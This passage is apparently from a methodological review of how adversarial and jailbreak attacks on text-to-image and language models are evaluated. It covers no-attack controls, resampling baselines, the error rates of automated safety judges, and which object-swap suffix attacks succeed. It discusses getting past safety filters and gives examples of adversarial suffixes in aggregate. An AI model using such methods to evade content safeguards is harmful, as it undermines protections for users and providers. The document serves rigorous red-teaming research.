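When the BSR is low, the attack may be failing because the model can't draw the target, and a high no-attack rate means that many successes would have happened without the attack. In tests of prohibited content, the original prompt usually requests that content already, so both controls start from the same text. With two tries per prompt and no filter, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced risky images for 79% of the T2I-RiskyPrompt prompts, so an attack could raise that rate by at most 21 points. Zhang and colleagues sensibly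 included the no-attack rate in their chart of attack results.

The BSR is a share of images, while Shahgir and colleagues judge suffixes by their three-of-five rule. An evaluator should apply the same rule to the direct request and the suffixes before comparing them. At a BSR of 0.30, the direct request would pass the three-of-five rule only about 16% of the time, so an attack that scored 16% on this target would do as well as the direct request. The BSR isn't a strict upper limit, though, because an altered prompt could work better than the plain target sentence.

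Measuring the BSR properly takes many images. Shahgir and colleagues generated 64 per sentence, more than the 50 per pair in the attack itself, and they list the number of images needed as a limitation. Even with 64, the standard error at a true rate of 0.9 is nearly four percentage points, so the measured rate for a target close to the 0.9 threshold can easily fall on the wrong side of it.

The no-attack rate matters most when an attack gets many tries. Suppose an unaltered prompt produces the target with 2% of seeds. Over 60 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

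1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70.

An attack that sends 60 queries to the image generator must therefore beat 70%, not 2%. If it reaches 75%, it has improved on generating 60 images without an attack by only five percentage points. Sixty queries is realistic, since the attacks that refine a prompt over 20 rounds can use that many images.

This calculation assumes every prompt has the same 2% chance. Real prompts have different chances, so the evaluator has to run the control instead of calculating its result from the one-shot average.

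When an attack aims to replace one object with another, the success rate without the attack may be close to zero. Zhang, Wang and Liu found that unaltered prompts produced one of their named objects in 0.1% of images, which would give about a 6% chance of at least one such image in 60 tries. Prohibited content is different because the original prompt often describes it.

### When resampling nearly matched the best attack

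Chouldechova and colleagues ran this control on a language model, starting from a large study that had compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. The study counted a goal as met if any of roughly 50 attempts succeeded, but gave the unaltered prompts only one attempt each. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the study, the unaltered prompts had scored 0.31.

Chouldechova and colleagues ran the same 160 prompts 50 times each on this model, with no jailbreak and at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the study had scored 0.88, with a margin of 0.04, and most of the others had scored below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues caution that the two figures are not directly comparable because the judges were not identical, although they expect the judges to agree in most cases.

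Some of the successes counted in the 0.83 were probably harmless answers, because these are the same 160 prompts that included the dating-app question. So the 0.83 also doesn't mean that repeated requests got harmful answers to 83% of harmful questions. The published attacks used the same prompts, so their scores have the same problem. The control still undermines the claim that the jailbreaks caused most of the successes.

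Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that any new attack reported with an any-of-K rate be required to beat repeated sampling. They also suggest a tougher control, in which each attempt makes a random change to the prompt. This control is worth using for images too, because the optimised attack of Du and colleagues beat random word changes by only about 12 percentage points on short prompts.

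## Judging the generated images

Measuring an attack's success rate requires deciding whether each generated image shows what the attacker wanted. The judge may be a person, a CLIP similarity score, a classifier that detects unsafe images, or a vision-language model, which answers questions about an image in text. All of these judges make mistakes, which can change the measured success rate by more than the difference between two attacks.

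### How well people agree

Shahgir and colleagues showed three volunteers 200 generated images, each with one checkbox for the input sentence and one for the target sentence. The volunteers could tick one, both or neither, and an image counted as a success only if it matched the target sentence and not the input sentence. Failed attacks often produce something other than the original object. For example, attempts to turn a backpack in a forest into a cabin sometimes produced people in a forest, or a cabin and a backpack together.

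A common measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of images on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them gives each answer. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The three pairs of volunteers scored 0.659, 0.736 and 0.779. Gwet's AC1, a related measure that Shahgir and colleagues calculated for all three together, was 0.765. They took the majority vote as the truth.

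Harm is harder to judge than whether an image shows a swan or a horse. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that people dispute what counts as stereotyping or hate speech, and that a judge's accuracy has no clear meaning until the evaluator has defined success. Even with written criteria, raters still disagree somewhat. For *Reading Scene States* (2026), three people applied the same rubric to 50 text answers from a vision-language model. Each pair agreed on 90% to 94% of the answers, but the success rate ranged from 76% to 82% depending on the rater.

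Human rating is also slow. Running one attack algorithm on HQ-Pairs produced 5,000 images, which would have required 15,000 judgments for three people to rate each image. Shahgir and colleagues therefore used the human labels to choose an automatic judge.

### Automatic judges on the object swaps

Shahgir and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP and two vision-language models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5. They asked the vision-language models whether the image matched the caption, yes or no. With CLIP, an image counted as a success if its similarity to the target sentence was above 1 − γ and its similarity to the input sentence was below γ. They set γ to the value that gave the best F1 score, a measure that combines missed successes and false alarms. This table shows how often each judge agreed with the human majority:

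| Judge | Accuracy with three classes (target, input, other) | Accuracy with two classes (success, failure) |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| CLIP | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| CLIP-336 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

All later experiments use InstructBLIP. With 200 images, the standard error of each accuracy is around three percentage points, so InstructBLIP's lead over LLaVA-1.5 could be due to chance. Its lead over CLIP is much too large to be due to chance, even though CLIP had the advantage of a tuned threshold.

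An accuracy of 0.70 may be worse than it looks, because a judge that rejected every image would also score 0.70 if only 30% of the images were real successes. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the judge's errors raise or lower the measured success rate, so readers can't use the 0.86 accuracy to correct the average success rate of 26.4% that Shahgir and colleagues reported for their attack.

CLIP scores partly track human judgments of whether an image fits the intended description. In *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025), four annotators rated this fit for 200 images. Images with CLIP scores above 0.26 mostly got the highest rating, and those below 0.23 mostly got the lowest. This trend supports comparing average scores over many images. It gives weaker support for using a pass mark on single images, because even unaltered prompts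 averaged only 0.288 on FLUX.1-schnell, barely above the 0.26 cut-off.

More recent vision-language models do better, at least on the tasks where researchers have checked them. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested attacks that put harmful text into pictures. Its judge, GPT-4o, had 92.5% agreement with three volunteers (κ = 0.85). *GenOlympiad* (2026) tested harmless images from five models. Three people answered each of 365 questions about the images, and the automatic pass-or-fail verdict matched the majority answer on 348 (95.3%).

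The *GenOlympiad* judge had to ground its answers in evidence from the image, and a fixed program then calculated the score. On 117 questions that needed such evidence, asking the vision-language model directly gave the human answer only 68.4% of the time. The grounded judge's rate of agreement with humans comes from a different set of questions, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure the exact benefit of grounding. The 68.4% figure is still a warning for evaluators who rely on a single yes-or-no question, as Shahgir and colleagues did in 2023 and as *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) did for five of its object types.

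### Classifiers for unsafe images

Evaluators long relied on specialised classifiers to detect prohibited content. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) lists NudeNet, Q16 and Stable Diffusion's safety checker among the early ones. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, while Q16 uses CLIP to recognise inappropriate images in general. The paper also describes a more recent move to large language models.

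Papers that use NudeNet to detect nudity differ in the score threshold they set and the body parts they count. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* counts an image as nude if NudeNet gives any exposed body part a score above 0.45. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.6 and includes exposed feet, armpits and bellies. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses 0.7 and only four labels, which cover genitals, female breasts and the anus. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raises the threshold to 0.8 because NudeNet gives many false positives at lower settings. A picture of bare feet could therefore count as a successful attack in *Beyond Text Prompts* but not in *Consistency-Preserving Concept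 Erasure*.

Generated images may also differ from the images used to train a classifier. *UnsafeBench* (2024) compared photographs and other real-world images with AI-generated ones and found the generated ones noisier and more complex. The two groups also separated by content in its plots.

*TEA* (2026), which tests a method for removing a concept from a model, gives examples of such errors. After the method removed nudity from FLUX.1-dev, NudeNet still counted some attacks as successful, and the paper shows some of the images that were false positives. The researchers then gave the same images to LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained for safety assessment, which doesn't rate an image as unsafe merely because a clothed person shows some skin. Under LlavaGuard, the success rates on two sets of adversarial prompts fell from 11.50% and 20.66% on the original model to well below 1% on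 the altered one. LlavaGuard misses many unsafe images, so the remaining rates could be too low, but the drop is real if it misses a similar share on both models.

Replacing the judge can also change which defence looks best. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) scored part of its results with both NudeNet and a classifier from Falconsai:

| Defence | Success rate with NudeNet | Success rate with Falconsai |
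|---|---|---|
| Text matching | 93.68% | 84.21% |
| Text classifier | 80.00% | 86.32% |
| Image classifier | 100% | 84.21% |
| CLIP-based image filter | 98.95% | 84.21% |
| SLD (change to the model) | 55.79% | 58.95% |
| ESD (change to the model) | 36.84% | 38.95% |

The paper's description of the trends as consistent holds for the main contrast, since both judges give much lower rates for the two changes to the model than for the four filters. Among the filters, however, the text classifier looks strongest under NudeNet and weakest under Falconsai. The percentages fit a test of 95 prompts, so its last place under Falconsai reflects a difference of only two prompts, but its clear lead under NudeNet is still absent under Falconsai.

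When two judges disagree, comparing them can't show which one is right. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* notes this about its own comparison and looks to human labels for further evidence. Jin and colleagues collected human labels for 6,000 harmless and 5,439 unsafe images from ten models and used them to test seven image checkers. GPT-4o found 86% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the harmless ones, while Q16 found 41% and wrongly flagged 6.4%.

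### From the measured rate to the true rate

The share of real successes that a judge marks as successes is its true positive rate (TPR), and the share of real failures that it marks as successes is its false positive rate (FPR). Let α be the true success rate. A share α of the images are real successes, of which the judge counts a fraction TPR. The remaining 1 − α are failures, of which it wrongly counts a fraction FPR. Chouldechova and colleagues add the two parts to get

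expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Solving for α gives

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The second formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with the judge's error rates estimated from human labels and a confidence interval reported.

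Suppose the measured success rate is 20%. If Q16 judged the images, correcting for its errors gives a true rate of (0.20 − 0.0635) / (0.4095 − 0.0635), or about 39%. If GPT-4o judged them, the corrected rate is (0.20 − 0.0290) / (0.8643 − 0.0290), or about 20%. The next table applies both formulas to all seven checkers that Jin and colleagues tested.

| Judge | TPR | FPR | True rate if the judge reports 20% | Reported rate if the true rate is 1% |
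|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 0.410 | 0.064 | 39% | 6.7% |
| Multihead Detector | 0.535 | 0.042 | 32% | 4.7% |
| Finetuned Multihead Detector | 0.547 | 0.058 | 29% | 6.2% |
| Azure Image Moderation | 0.214 | 0.001 | 94% | 0.3% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 0.040 | 0.003 | Impossible | 0.3% |
| LlavaGuard | 0.449 | 0.041 | 39% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.864 | 0.029 | 20% | 3.7% |

These conversions assume that a judge has the same error rates on an attack's images as on the test set. Jin and colleagues generated their harmless images from benign prompts, and such images are probably easier to recognise as harmless than the borderline images from failed attacks. A judge's false positive rate could therefore be higher in an attack study than on the test set.

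### Why low rates come out too high

If an attack never works, every measured success is a false positive, so the measured success rate equals the judge's false positive rate, which is about 6% for Q16. If the true success rate is 1%, the measured rate would be nearly seven times as high with Q16 and nearly four times as high with GPT-4o.

As the true rate rises, missed successes start to outweigh the false alarms. The two balance at

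α = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR),

which is about 10% for Q16 and 18% for GPT-4o. Below this point the measured rate is too high, and above it too low. GPT-4o's 20% came out almost unchanged because it happens to lie close to the balance point, and at a true rate of 80% GPT-4o would report only 70%.

A judge that underestimates the success rate in a validation sample can overestimate it elsewhere. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the majority vote of human raters on 375 text responses, 64% of which were unsafe. The judge missed 7.9% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 8.9% of the safe ones. The paper concludes that its automatic rates are, if anything, slightly too low. With these error rates, that is true only when more than about 53% of responses are unsafe. If 5% were unsafe, the measured rate would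 be 13%.

False positives do even more damage when evaluators use an any-of-K rule. If none of the K images for a goal is a real success, the chance that the judge still flags at least one is

1 − (1 − FPR)ᴷ,

provided that its errors are independent. For five images, this is 28% with Q16 and 14% with GPT-4o. For 60 images, it is 98% and 83%, so almost any attack would appear to work. A three-of-five rule offers much better protection, because Q16 would wrongly pass only about 0.2% of such goals. Real errors probably cluster, as when a prompt keeps producing swimwear that the judge mistakes for nudity. Clustering makes the any-of-K problem smaller and the majority rule less safe than these figures suggest. An evaluator who reports an any-of-K rate should therefore have people check the flagged images before counting the goals as met.

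### When the correction breaks down

The correction divides by TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires J to differ from zero, since a judge with J = 0 flags successes and failures at the same rate and its verdicts contain no information. A small nonzero J can also produce impossible results. OpenAI Omni-Moderation has a J of 0.037, so a measured rate of 20% would convert to a true rate of more than 500%. Such a result would mean that the error rates from Jin and colleagues can't hold for the images being judged.

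The formula can also give a negative result, such as −4% if the rate measured with Q16 were 5%. This may happen by chance or because the judge's false positive rate is lower on these images than on the calibration set (the human-labelled images used to estimate the judge's errors). Setting the result to zero would hide the problem.

A small J also magnifies uncertainty. A standard error of two percentage points in the measured rate becomes 5.8 points after the correction for Q16 and 2.4 points for GPT-4o. Errors in the estimated TPR and FPR add more uncertainty. For example, if Q16's FPR on the attack's images were 10% instead of 6.4%, a measured rate of 20% would be corrected to 32% instead of 39%.

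Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied these problems for language-model judges and cites earlier work showing that a corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the raw one. He also tested a different method, PPI++, which uses

corrected rate = human rate on the labelled sample + λ · (judge's rate on the full set − judge's rate on the labelled sample).

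The weight λ, chosen to reduce the variance, controls how much the judge's verdicts count. The formula does not divide by J, so a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but does not push it to extreme values. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% confidence intervals from PPI++ still contained the true value about 95% of the time. However, each model needs its own human labels.

### Unequal errors across models and attacks

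A comparison keeps the right order on average if the judge makes the same errors on every model and J is positive. But judges can make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, A and B, which both have a true success rate of 0.5. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet it reports 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B.

These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on system A, compared with 0.90 and 0.30 on system B:

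A: 0.76 · 0.5 + 0.16 · 0.5 = 0.46

B: 0.90 · 0.5 + 0.30 · 0.5 = 0.60.

The 14-point difference arises only because the judge is more likely to label B's outputs as successes. Testing more prompts would only make this false difference look more certain.

Correcting both rates with the same error rates makes the comparison worse. Using B's error rates gives the correct 0.50 for B, but (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 0.27, for A, so the gap grows from 14 points to 23. Correcting each system with its own error rates gives 0.50 for both.

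Fiedler found the same danger in real data. He used two language models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, to judge the answers of two others, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. In the more severe of his two test subjects, a correction with shared error rates ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. He recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, but warns that a difference near zero isn't enough to justify sharing error rates. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, J is 0.60 for both systems even though their error rates differ, so evaluators need to compare the TPR and the FPR separately.

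Other work on language models has found such differences between judges. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results in which a rule-based judge gave a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. Attacks can also affect the judge. Nonsense suffixes may lead a model to make things up, and some judges wrongly count the result as harmful compliance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that a judge's accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model, and that good results on ordinary data often did not carry over to attacked outputs.

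There is less direct evidence for images, but the same thing could easily happen. If a defence replaces nudity with lightly clothed people, NudeNet's false positive rate will probably be higher on the defended model, which would make the defence look weaker than it is. In object swaps, one attack might produce clear pictures of a horse while another produces something between a horse and a swan, which would be harder for any judge to classify.

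Researchers who vary one factor in an experiment should check whether the judge's errors vary with it. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) reports such a check for attacks that use images to influence a vision-language model's text. A human annotator labelled 250 outputs from four conditions. Replacing the judge's verdicts with the human ones would raise the success rate by 7.2 points in the baseline condition and lower it by 3.4 points in another. The paper's main rankings stayed the same, but the judge's errors alone could create a difference of more than ten points between those two conditions.

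### Judges that share a weakness with the attack or filter

Du and colleagues used the same CLIP classifier to search for prompts and to judge the resulting images, so their search could find prompts whose images the classifier misclassifies. Raising the classifier's true positive rate on ordinary images would not fix this, because the search looks for exceptions.

CLIP is easy to mislead when an attacker can edit the image itself. In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024), changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 was enough to give unedited source images and pure noise higher CLIP scores than successful edits. Someone who can only change the prompt has much less control over the pixels, so this test doesn't show how often prompt attacks exploit the weakness.

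Sharing CLIP between the search and the judge is also a problem, though a milder one, when the search uses only text vectors, as it does for Shahgir and colleagues. Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes its text encoder from CLIP ViT-L/14, and *Beyond Text Prompts* uses the same network to judge objects in tests that include this model. If CLIP wrongly places an odd combination of words close to "horse", the attack may find it, and the judge may then accept the resulting picture. Shahariar and colleagues also used a CLIP judge in their study of word swaps. InstructBLIP was the better choice for Shahgir and colleagues because it was more accurate and didn't supply the score that their search maximised.

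A judge may also favour images from its own developer's model. *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025) combined the verdicts of three vision-language models to reduce this risk.

Jin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if an image gets past the image checker and a separate judge then finds it harmful. If the same classifier serves as both checker and judge, with the same threshold, it will judge every image that passes to be harmless, and the success rate will be zero whatever the images show. If the evaluator leaves out the judge, the result is only a bypass rate.

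Using similar classifiers as filter and judge causes a weaker form of the same problem. Multihead Detector and Q16 both use CLIP features, so unsafe images that get past Multihead Detector are likely to look harmless to Q16 too, and Q16 would probably miss more of them than its usual 59%. Jin and colleagues used a much better combination, with Multihead Detector as the filter and GPT-4o as the judge, and also had people verify the results. Even so, GPT-4o's TPR of 0.86 was measured on a general set of unsafe images, and it could be lower on images that get past a filter.

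### How to validate a judge

An evaluator should first write down what counts as a success, including in ambiguous cases such as a picture with both a swan and a horse. At least three people should then label a sample of images without seeing the judge's verdict or knowing which model and attack produced each image. The annotators for *GenOlympiad* saw neither the model's name nor the automatic answers.

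The sample has to include every combination of model and attack in the comparison, and the no-attack control. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark of world knowledge in image generators, compared its judge with people on 480 images, about 80 from each of six models, for both single checklist questions and the final verdict. An attack study can compare its judge with people on single images and on the verdict under its success rule. But 80 images per model may be too few when successes are rare. At a success rate of 20%, about 16 of the 80 would be successes, and a TPR of 0.86 would have a standard error of nearly nine percentage points.

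Labelling flagged and unflagged images separately makes better use of the raters' time. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 1,000 images. People label 100 of the flagged images and confirm 85, then label 100 of the unflagged images and find four successes that the judge missed. The estimated true rate is

0.20 · 0.85 + 0.80 · 0.04 = 0.202.

The judge therefore flagged 0.170 of the 0.202 that were successes, a TPR of 84%, and 0.030 of the 0.798 that were not, an FPR of 3.8%. Checking only the flagged images would have given a success rate of 17%, because it leaves out the successes the judge missed. The unflagged group needs more than 100 labels, since each success found there adds 0.8 percentage points to the estimate. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* used a similar weighted design and took extra samples near the judge's threshold, where verdicts are most likely to change.

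For each model and attack, the evaluator should report the agreement among the raters, the agreement between the judge and the raters' majority, and the judge's TPR and FPR with the number of images behind each. A high agreement score can't replace the TPR and FPR. In *Reading Scene States*, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human majority on 92% of the 50 answers, with a kappa of 0.78. But people counted 40 successes and the judge counted 36, so all four disagreements must have been successes that the judge missed. The success rate based on the judge's labels was therefore 72% instead of 80%. The judge labeled all ten failures correctly, but ten is far too few to establish a low false positive rate.

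## Which object replacements succeed, and in which direction

The same attack turns a horse into a swan nine times out of ten but never turns a swan into a horse. Shahgir and colleagues designed their study to find out what explains such gaps. The 2023 version of their paper shows that the 100 hand-made pairs are 50 pairs of sentences, each attacked in both directions. For each direction, they ran the search ten times on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and assessed every suffix with InstructBLIP and the three-of-five rule. The same procedure on the 1,000 ordered COCO-Pairs requires 50,000 images.

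Testing a replacement in both directions keeps the model, the search budget, the rest of the sentence and the distance between the two sentences in the text encoder's space the same. None of these can therefore explain why the replacement works in one direction and not the other.

### Success rates in both directions

The swaps below show the asymmetry most clearly. Each rate comes from ten suffixes.

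| Scene | Easier direction | Success rate | Success rate in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming in a lake | Horse to swan | 90% | 0% |
| Swimming in an aquarium | Fish to turtle | 90% | 0% |
| On a mountain | Cabin to backpack | 90% | 20% |
| In the sky at sunset | Plane to hot air balloon | 80% | 0% |
| Doodle on a blackboard | Dog to light bulb | 80% | 0% |
| Surroundings of an owl | Forest to shopping mall | 70% | 0% |
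| On a tree branch | Birdhouse to jack-o'-lantern | 60% | 0% |
| Dancing in the rain | Human to robot | 60% | 0% |

The largest gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance. If both directions had the same true rate, nine successes would all fall in one direction only about once in 8,000 comparisons. Six successes would do so about once in 90, so a search through 50 pairs could turn up one such split by chance. The paper's overview figure gives 1.5% for turtle to fish instead of 0%. Ten runs can only give multiples of 10%, so the 1.5% must come from a different count.

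Some pairs show no clear asymmetry. Turning a man reading in a library into a woman worked in 70% of runs, and the reverse worked in 50%. That is a difference of two runs, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about two-thirds of the time. Swaps between a dragon and a knight beside a treasure chest failed in both directions. An explanation of the asymmetry therefore has to cover both why some pairs work at all and which direction works better.

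Shahgir and colleagues noticed that the search tends to put the target word into the suffix, which helps explain how the attacks work. They print a successful suffix for seven of the swaps in the table (all except the horse and the swan), and each one contains the target noun, part of it or a closely related word, such as "tortoise" for the turtle and "pumpkin" for the jack-o'-lantern. When they banned the word "castle" from an attack targeting a castle, the search used "palace", "chateau" or fragments that spell "castle", and they saw no loss of effectiveness.

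The altered prompt therefore often names both objects, and the success rate partly measures which of the two the model draws. Du and colleagues saw a similar effect without any attack, when a peafowl almost completely replaced a mountain in the image. A simple control would be to append only the target noun, without any search, and test both directions. If adding "swan" alone replaced the horse most of the time, the asymmetry would mainly reflect how the model handles two competing nouns.

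For some pairs, adding the target object's noun alone is probably not enough. Two added tokens could turn a red panda in a forest into a car, but turning a guitar in a music store into a piano took all five added tokens, even though one of them was "piano".

A rate of zero could also mean that the search failed. Shahgir and colleagues wanted a strong attack so that low rates would reflect the model and not the algorithm. But in the 2023 version, they attribute images that match neither sentence to searches that got stuck before reaching the target. An evaluator could check for this by comparing how close the suffixes get to the target's text vectors in each direction. If the suffixes for swan to horse get as close as those for horse to swan and still produce no horses, the obstacle is image generation. If they stop further away, the obstacle is the search or the text encoder.

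### Three candidate predictors

Shahgir and colleagues tested three measures that an evaluator can calculate without running an attack. For each, they report the Pearson and Spearman correlations with ASR over HQ-Pairs. The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, while the Spearman correlation uses only their rank order.

| Predictor | Pearson | Spearman |
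|---|---|---|
| Perplexity difference | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Base success rate (BSR) of the target | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Baseline distance difference | −0.39 | −0.46 |

**Perplexity difference.** Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a sentence. For a sentence of n tokens x₁ to xₙ, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)),

where P is the probability that the language model gives each token after the ones before it. A natural sentence has a low perplexity. The predictor is

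perplexity difference = perplexity(target) − perplexity(input).

Shahgir and colleagues measured perplexity with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 because its scores matched human judgement better than those of two other language models. They expected more natural target sentences to be easier to reach, which would give a negative correlation, but found practically none. The rank correlation is also close to zero, so outliers don't explain the lack of a relationship. In the aquarium example, the direction that worked was from fish to turtle, even though the turtle sentence is much less natural, with a perplexity of 242 compared with 93 for the fish sentence.

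**Base success rate.** A target that the model rarely draws when asked directly should also be hard to produce with a suffix, and the correlation of 0.28 is consistent with this. Some of the correlation may come from the judge, because InstructBLIP assessed the images from both the direct requests and the attacks. If it often fails to recognise an object, both measured rates fall.

Suppose the model draws a target in 95% of images when asked, but the judge recognises it in only 80% of those images. The measured BSR is then 0.76, which makes the target look difficult. If an attack produces this target in 60% of its images, the three-of-five rule should pass 68% of suffixes, but with this judge it passes 46%. Human checks of images from a few low-BSR targets would show whether the model or the judge causes the low scores.

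**Baseline distance difference.** The third measure starts from the idea that a model has a default object for each scene, which it draws when the prompt doesn't name one. Shahgir and colleagues look for this default with a blank-noun probe:

1. Replace the noun with the padding token. For the lake, this gives "a [blank] swimming in a lake". In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the padding token is an exclamation mark.
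2. Run the target, the input and the blank sentence through the text encoder.
3. Join the 77 vectors of each sentence end to end, so that each sentence becomes one long vector.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the target to the blank sentence, and of the input to the blank sentence. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and it falls as they diverge.
5. Subtract the second similarity from the first.

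The printed formula is

baseline distance difference = cos(target, blank) − cos(input, blank).

Swapping the input and the target reverses the sign, so each pair has one negative and one positive direction. The average success rate was 0.40 in the negative directions and 0.12 in the positive ones. The comparison is fairer because both averages cover the same 50 pairs of sentences, so a scene that is easy or hard in general affects both.

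The measure can't explain every result, though. Replacing the dragon with the knight failed, and so did the reverse, even though the measure must have had the favourable sign in one of those directions.

### Nearer to the blank, or further away?

Shahgir and colleagues argue that targets closer to the blank sentence are easier to produce, but their formula contradicts this. They reason that if a suffix weakens the word "fish", the model falls back on its default for an aquarium, which they say is a turtle, although people would expect a fish. Similarity rises as two sentences get closer, so a target near the blank should give a positive value, yet attacks succeeded more often when the value was negative. Read literally, this means suffixes work better towards the noun that is further from the blank. The formula is the same in the 2023 version and the version published in Findings of ACL 2024.

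The obvious fix is to read "cos" as cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. The 1s cancel in the subtraction, so this only reverses the sign, and a negative value then means the target is nearer. This reading fits the measure's name and the remark about turtles.

The published examples give some reason to doubt this repair. The calculation compares the long vectors position by position. The blank takes up one token and "hot air balloon" at least three, so the rest of the sentence shifts by at least two positions. The longer phrase should therefore score as less similar to the blank, whatever it means. Shahgir and colleagues give values for seven swaps. In four of them, one phrase has more words than the other: hot air balloon, shopping mall, jack-o'-lantern and light bulb. In all four, the value is negative when the longer phrase is the target, as the literal formula would tend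 to produce.

Four hand-picked examples are too few to settle whether the default-object explanation is right, and it remains unproven. If the literal formula produced the results, they fit better with the idea that a noun that changes the text vectors a lot may dominate a prompt that names two objects. Robots and jack-o'-lanterns were the easier targets, though they are hardly the default objects for their scenes.

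The measure can predict success under either reading, as long as evaluators calculate it the way the study did. They can check the sign by consulting the released code or recalculating a published example. Turtle to fish has a value of +0.05, robot to human +0.1, and cabin to backpack −0.08. These three are good test cases because each noun is a single word.

Other placeholders, such as "something" or "an object", are also worth testing. An exclamation mark in the middle of a sentence is punctuation as well as padding, so the encoder may not treat it as a missing noun. If changing the placeholder reversed the sign for many pairs, the measure would depend more on the placeholder than on the model's defaults.

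### Combining the base success rate and the distance measure

Shahgir and colleagues then sorted the pairs into four groups, splitting the BSR at 0.9 and the baseline distance difference at zero.

| BSR of the target | Baseline distance difference | HQ-Pairs: number | HQ-Pairs: ASR | COCO-Pairs: number | COCO-Pairs: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Negative | 27 | 0.60 | 239 | 0.349 |
| High | Positive | 31 | 0.171 | 226 | 0.213 |
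| Low | Negative | 23 | 0.174 | 260 | 0.129 |
| Low | Positive | 19 | 0.047 | 274 | 0.087 |

The COCO-Pairs groups add up to 999 instead of 1,000, which is too small a discrepancy to matter.

In HQ-Pairs, the two predictors are about equally useful. The success rate is about 3.5 times as high when BSR is high as when it is low, regardless of the sign of the distance difference. It is about 3.6 times as high when the distance difference is negative as when it is positive, regardless of BSR. The effects multiply, so the first group, which combines a high BSR with a negative distance difference, has a much higher success rate than the other three.

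In COCO-Pairs, the larger set, BSR matters more than the distance difference. A high BSR is still associated with a success rate about 2.5 times as high, but a negative distance difference is associated with one only about 1.5 times as high. A high BSR adds 22 percentage points when the distance difference is negative and 13 when it is positive. A negative distance difference adds 14 points when the BSR is high and only 4 when it is low.

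Flaws in the automatic pairs, such as the two zebra captions, are unlikely to be the only reason for the smaller differences, although that is the explanation Shahgir and colleagues give. Pairs that could never succeed, if spread evenly over the four groups, would lower all four rates in the same proportion and leave the ratios between them unchanged. But the rate in the first group fell from 0.60 to 0.349, while the rate in the last rose from 0.047 to 0.087. False positives from the judge could narrow the ratios, since they would add successes to every group.

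Chance may also have exaggerated the contrast in HQ-Pairs. Each of its groups contains only 19 to 31 pairs, and the ten runs on one pair are not independent evidence about pairs in general. If every pair in the first group either always succeeded or always failed, the standard error of the group's 0.60 success rate would be about 0.09. The gap between 0.60 and 0.171 would still be too large to attribute to chance, but chance could explain the gap between 0.174 and 0.047.

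A repetition on Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the same highest and lowest groups, so the pattern isn't peculiar to one version of the model.

### Predicting a new swap

In their abstract, Shahgir and colleagues report conditions under which attacks succeed 60% of the time and others under which the rate drops below 5%. Those figures describe the 100 hand-made pairs, and predictions for new pairs have to be tested on pairs that weren't used to set the rule. Zero is a natural threshold for the distance measure, but 0.9 is not an obvious one for the BSR. In 2023, they wrote that they had chosen 0.9 based on performance on a holdout set (data kept out of the main analysis), but they didn't describe that set. The ACL version gives the threshold without this explanation. Readers therefore can't tell how much the choice of threshold contributed to the 60%.

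COCO-Pairs is the closest thing to a fresh test because it applies the same thresholds to different sentences. The success rate was 35% in the first group, rather than the expected 60%, and 9% in the last group, rather than 5%. The first group's rate was still about four times the last group's, so the predictors are informative, but they are much less reliable than the hand-made pairs suggest.

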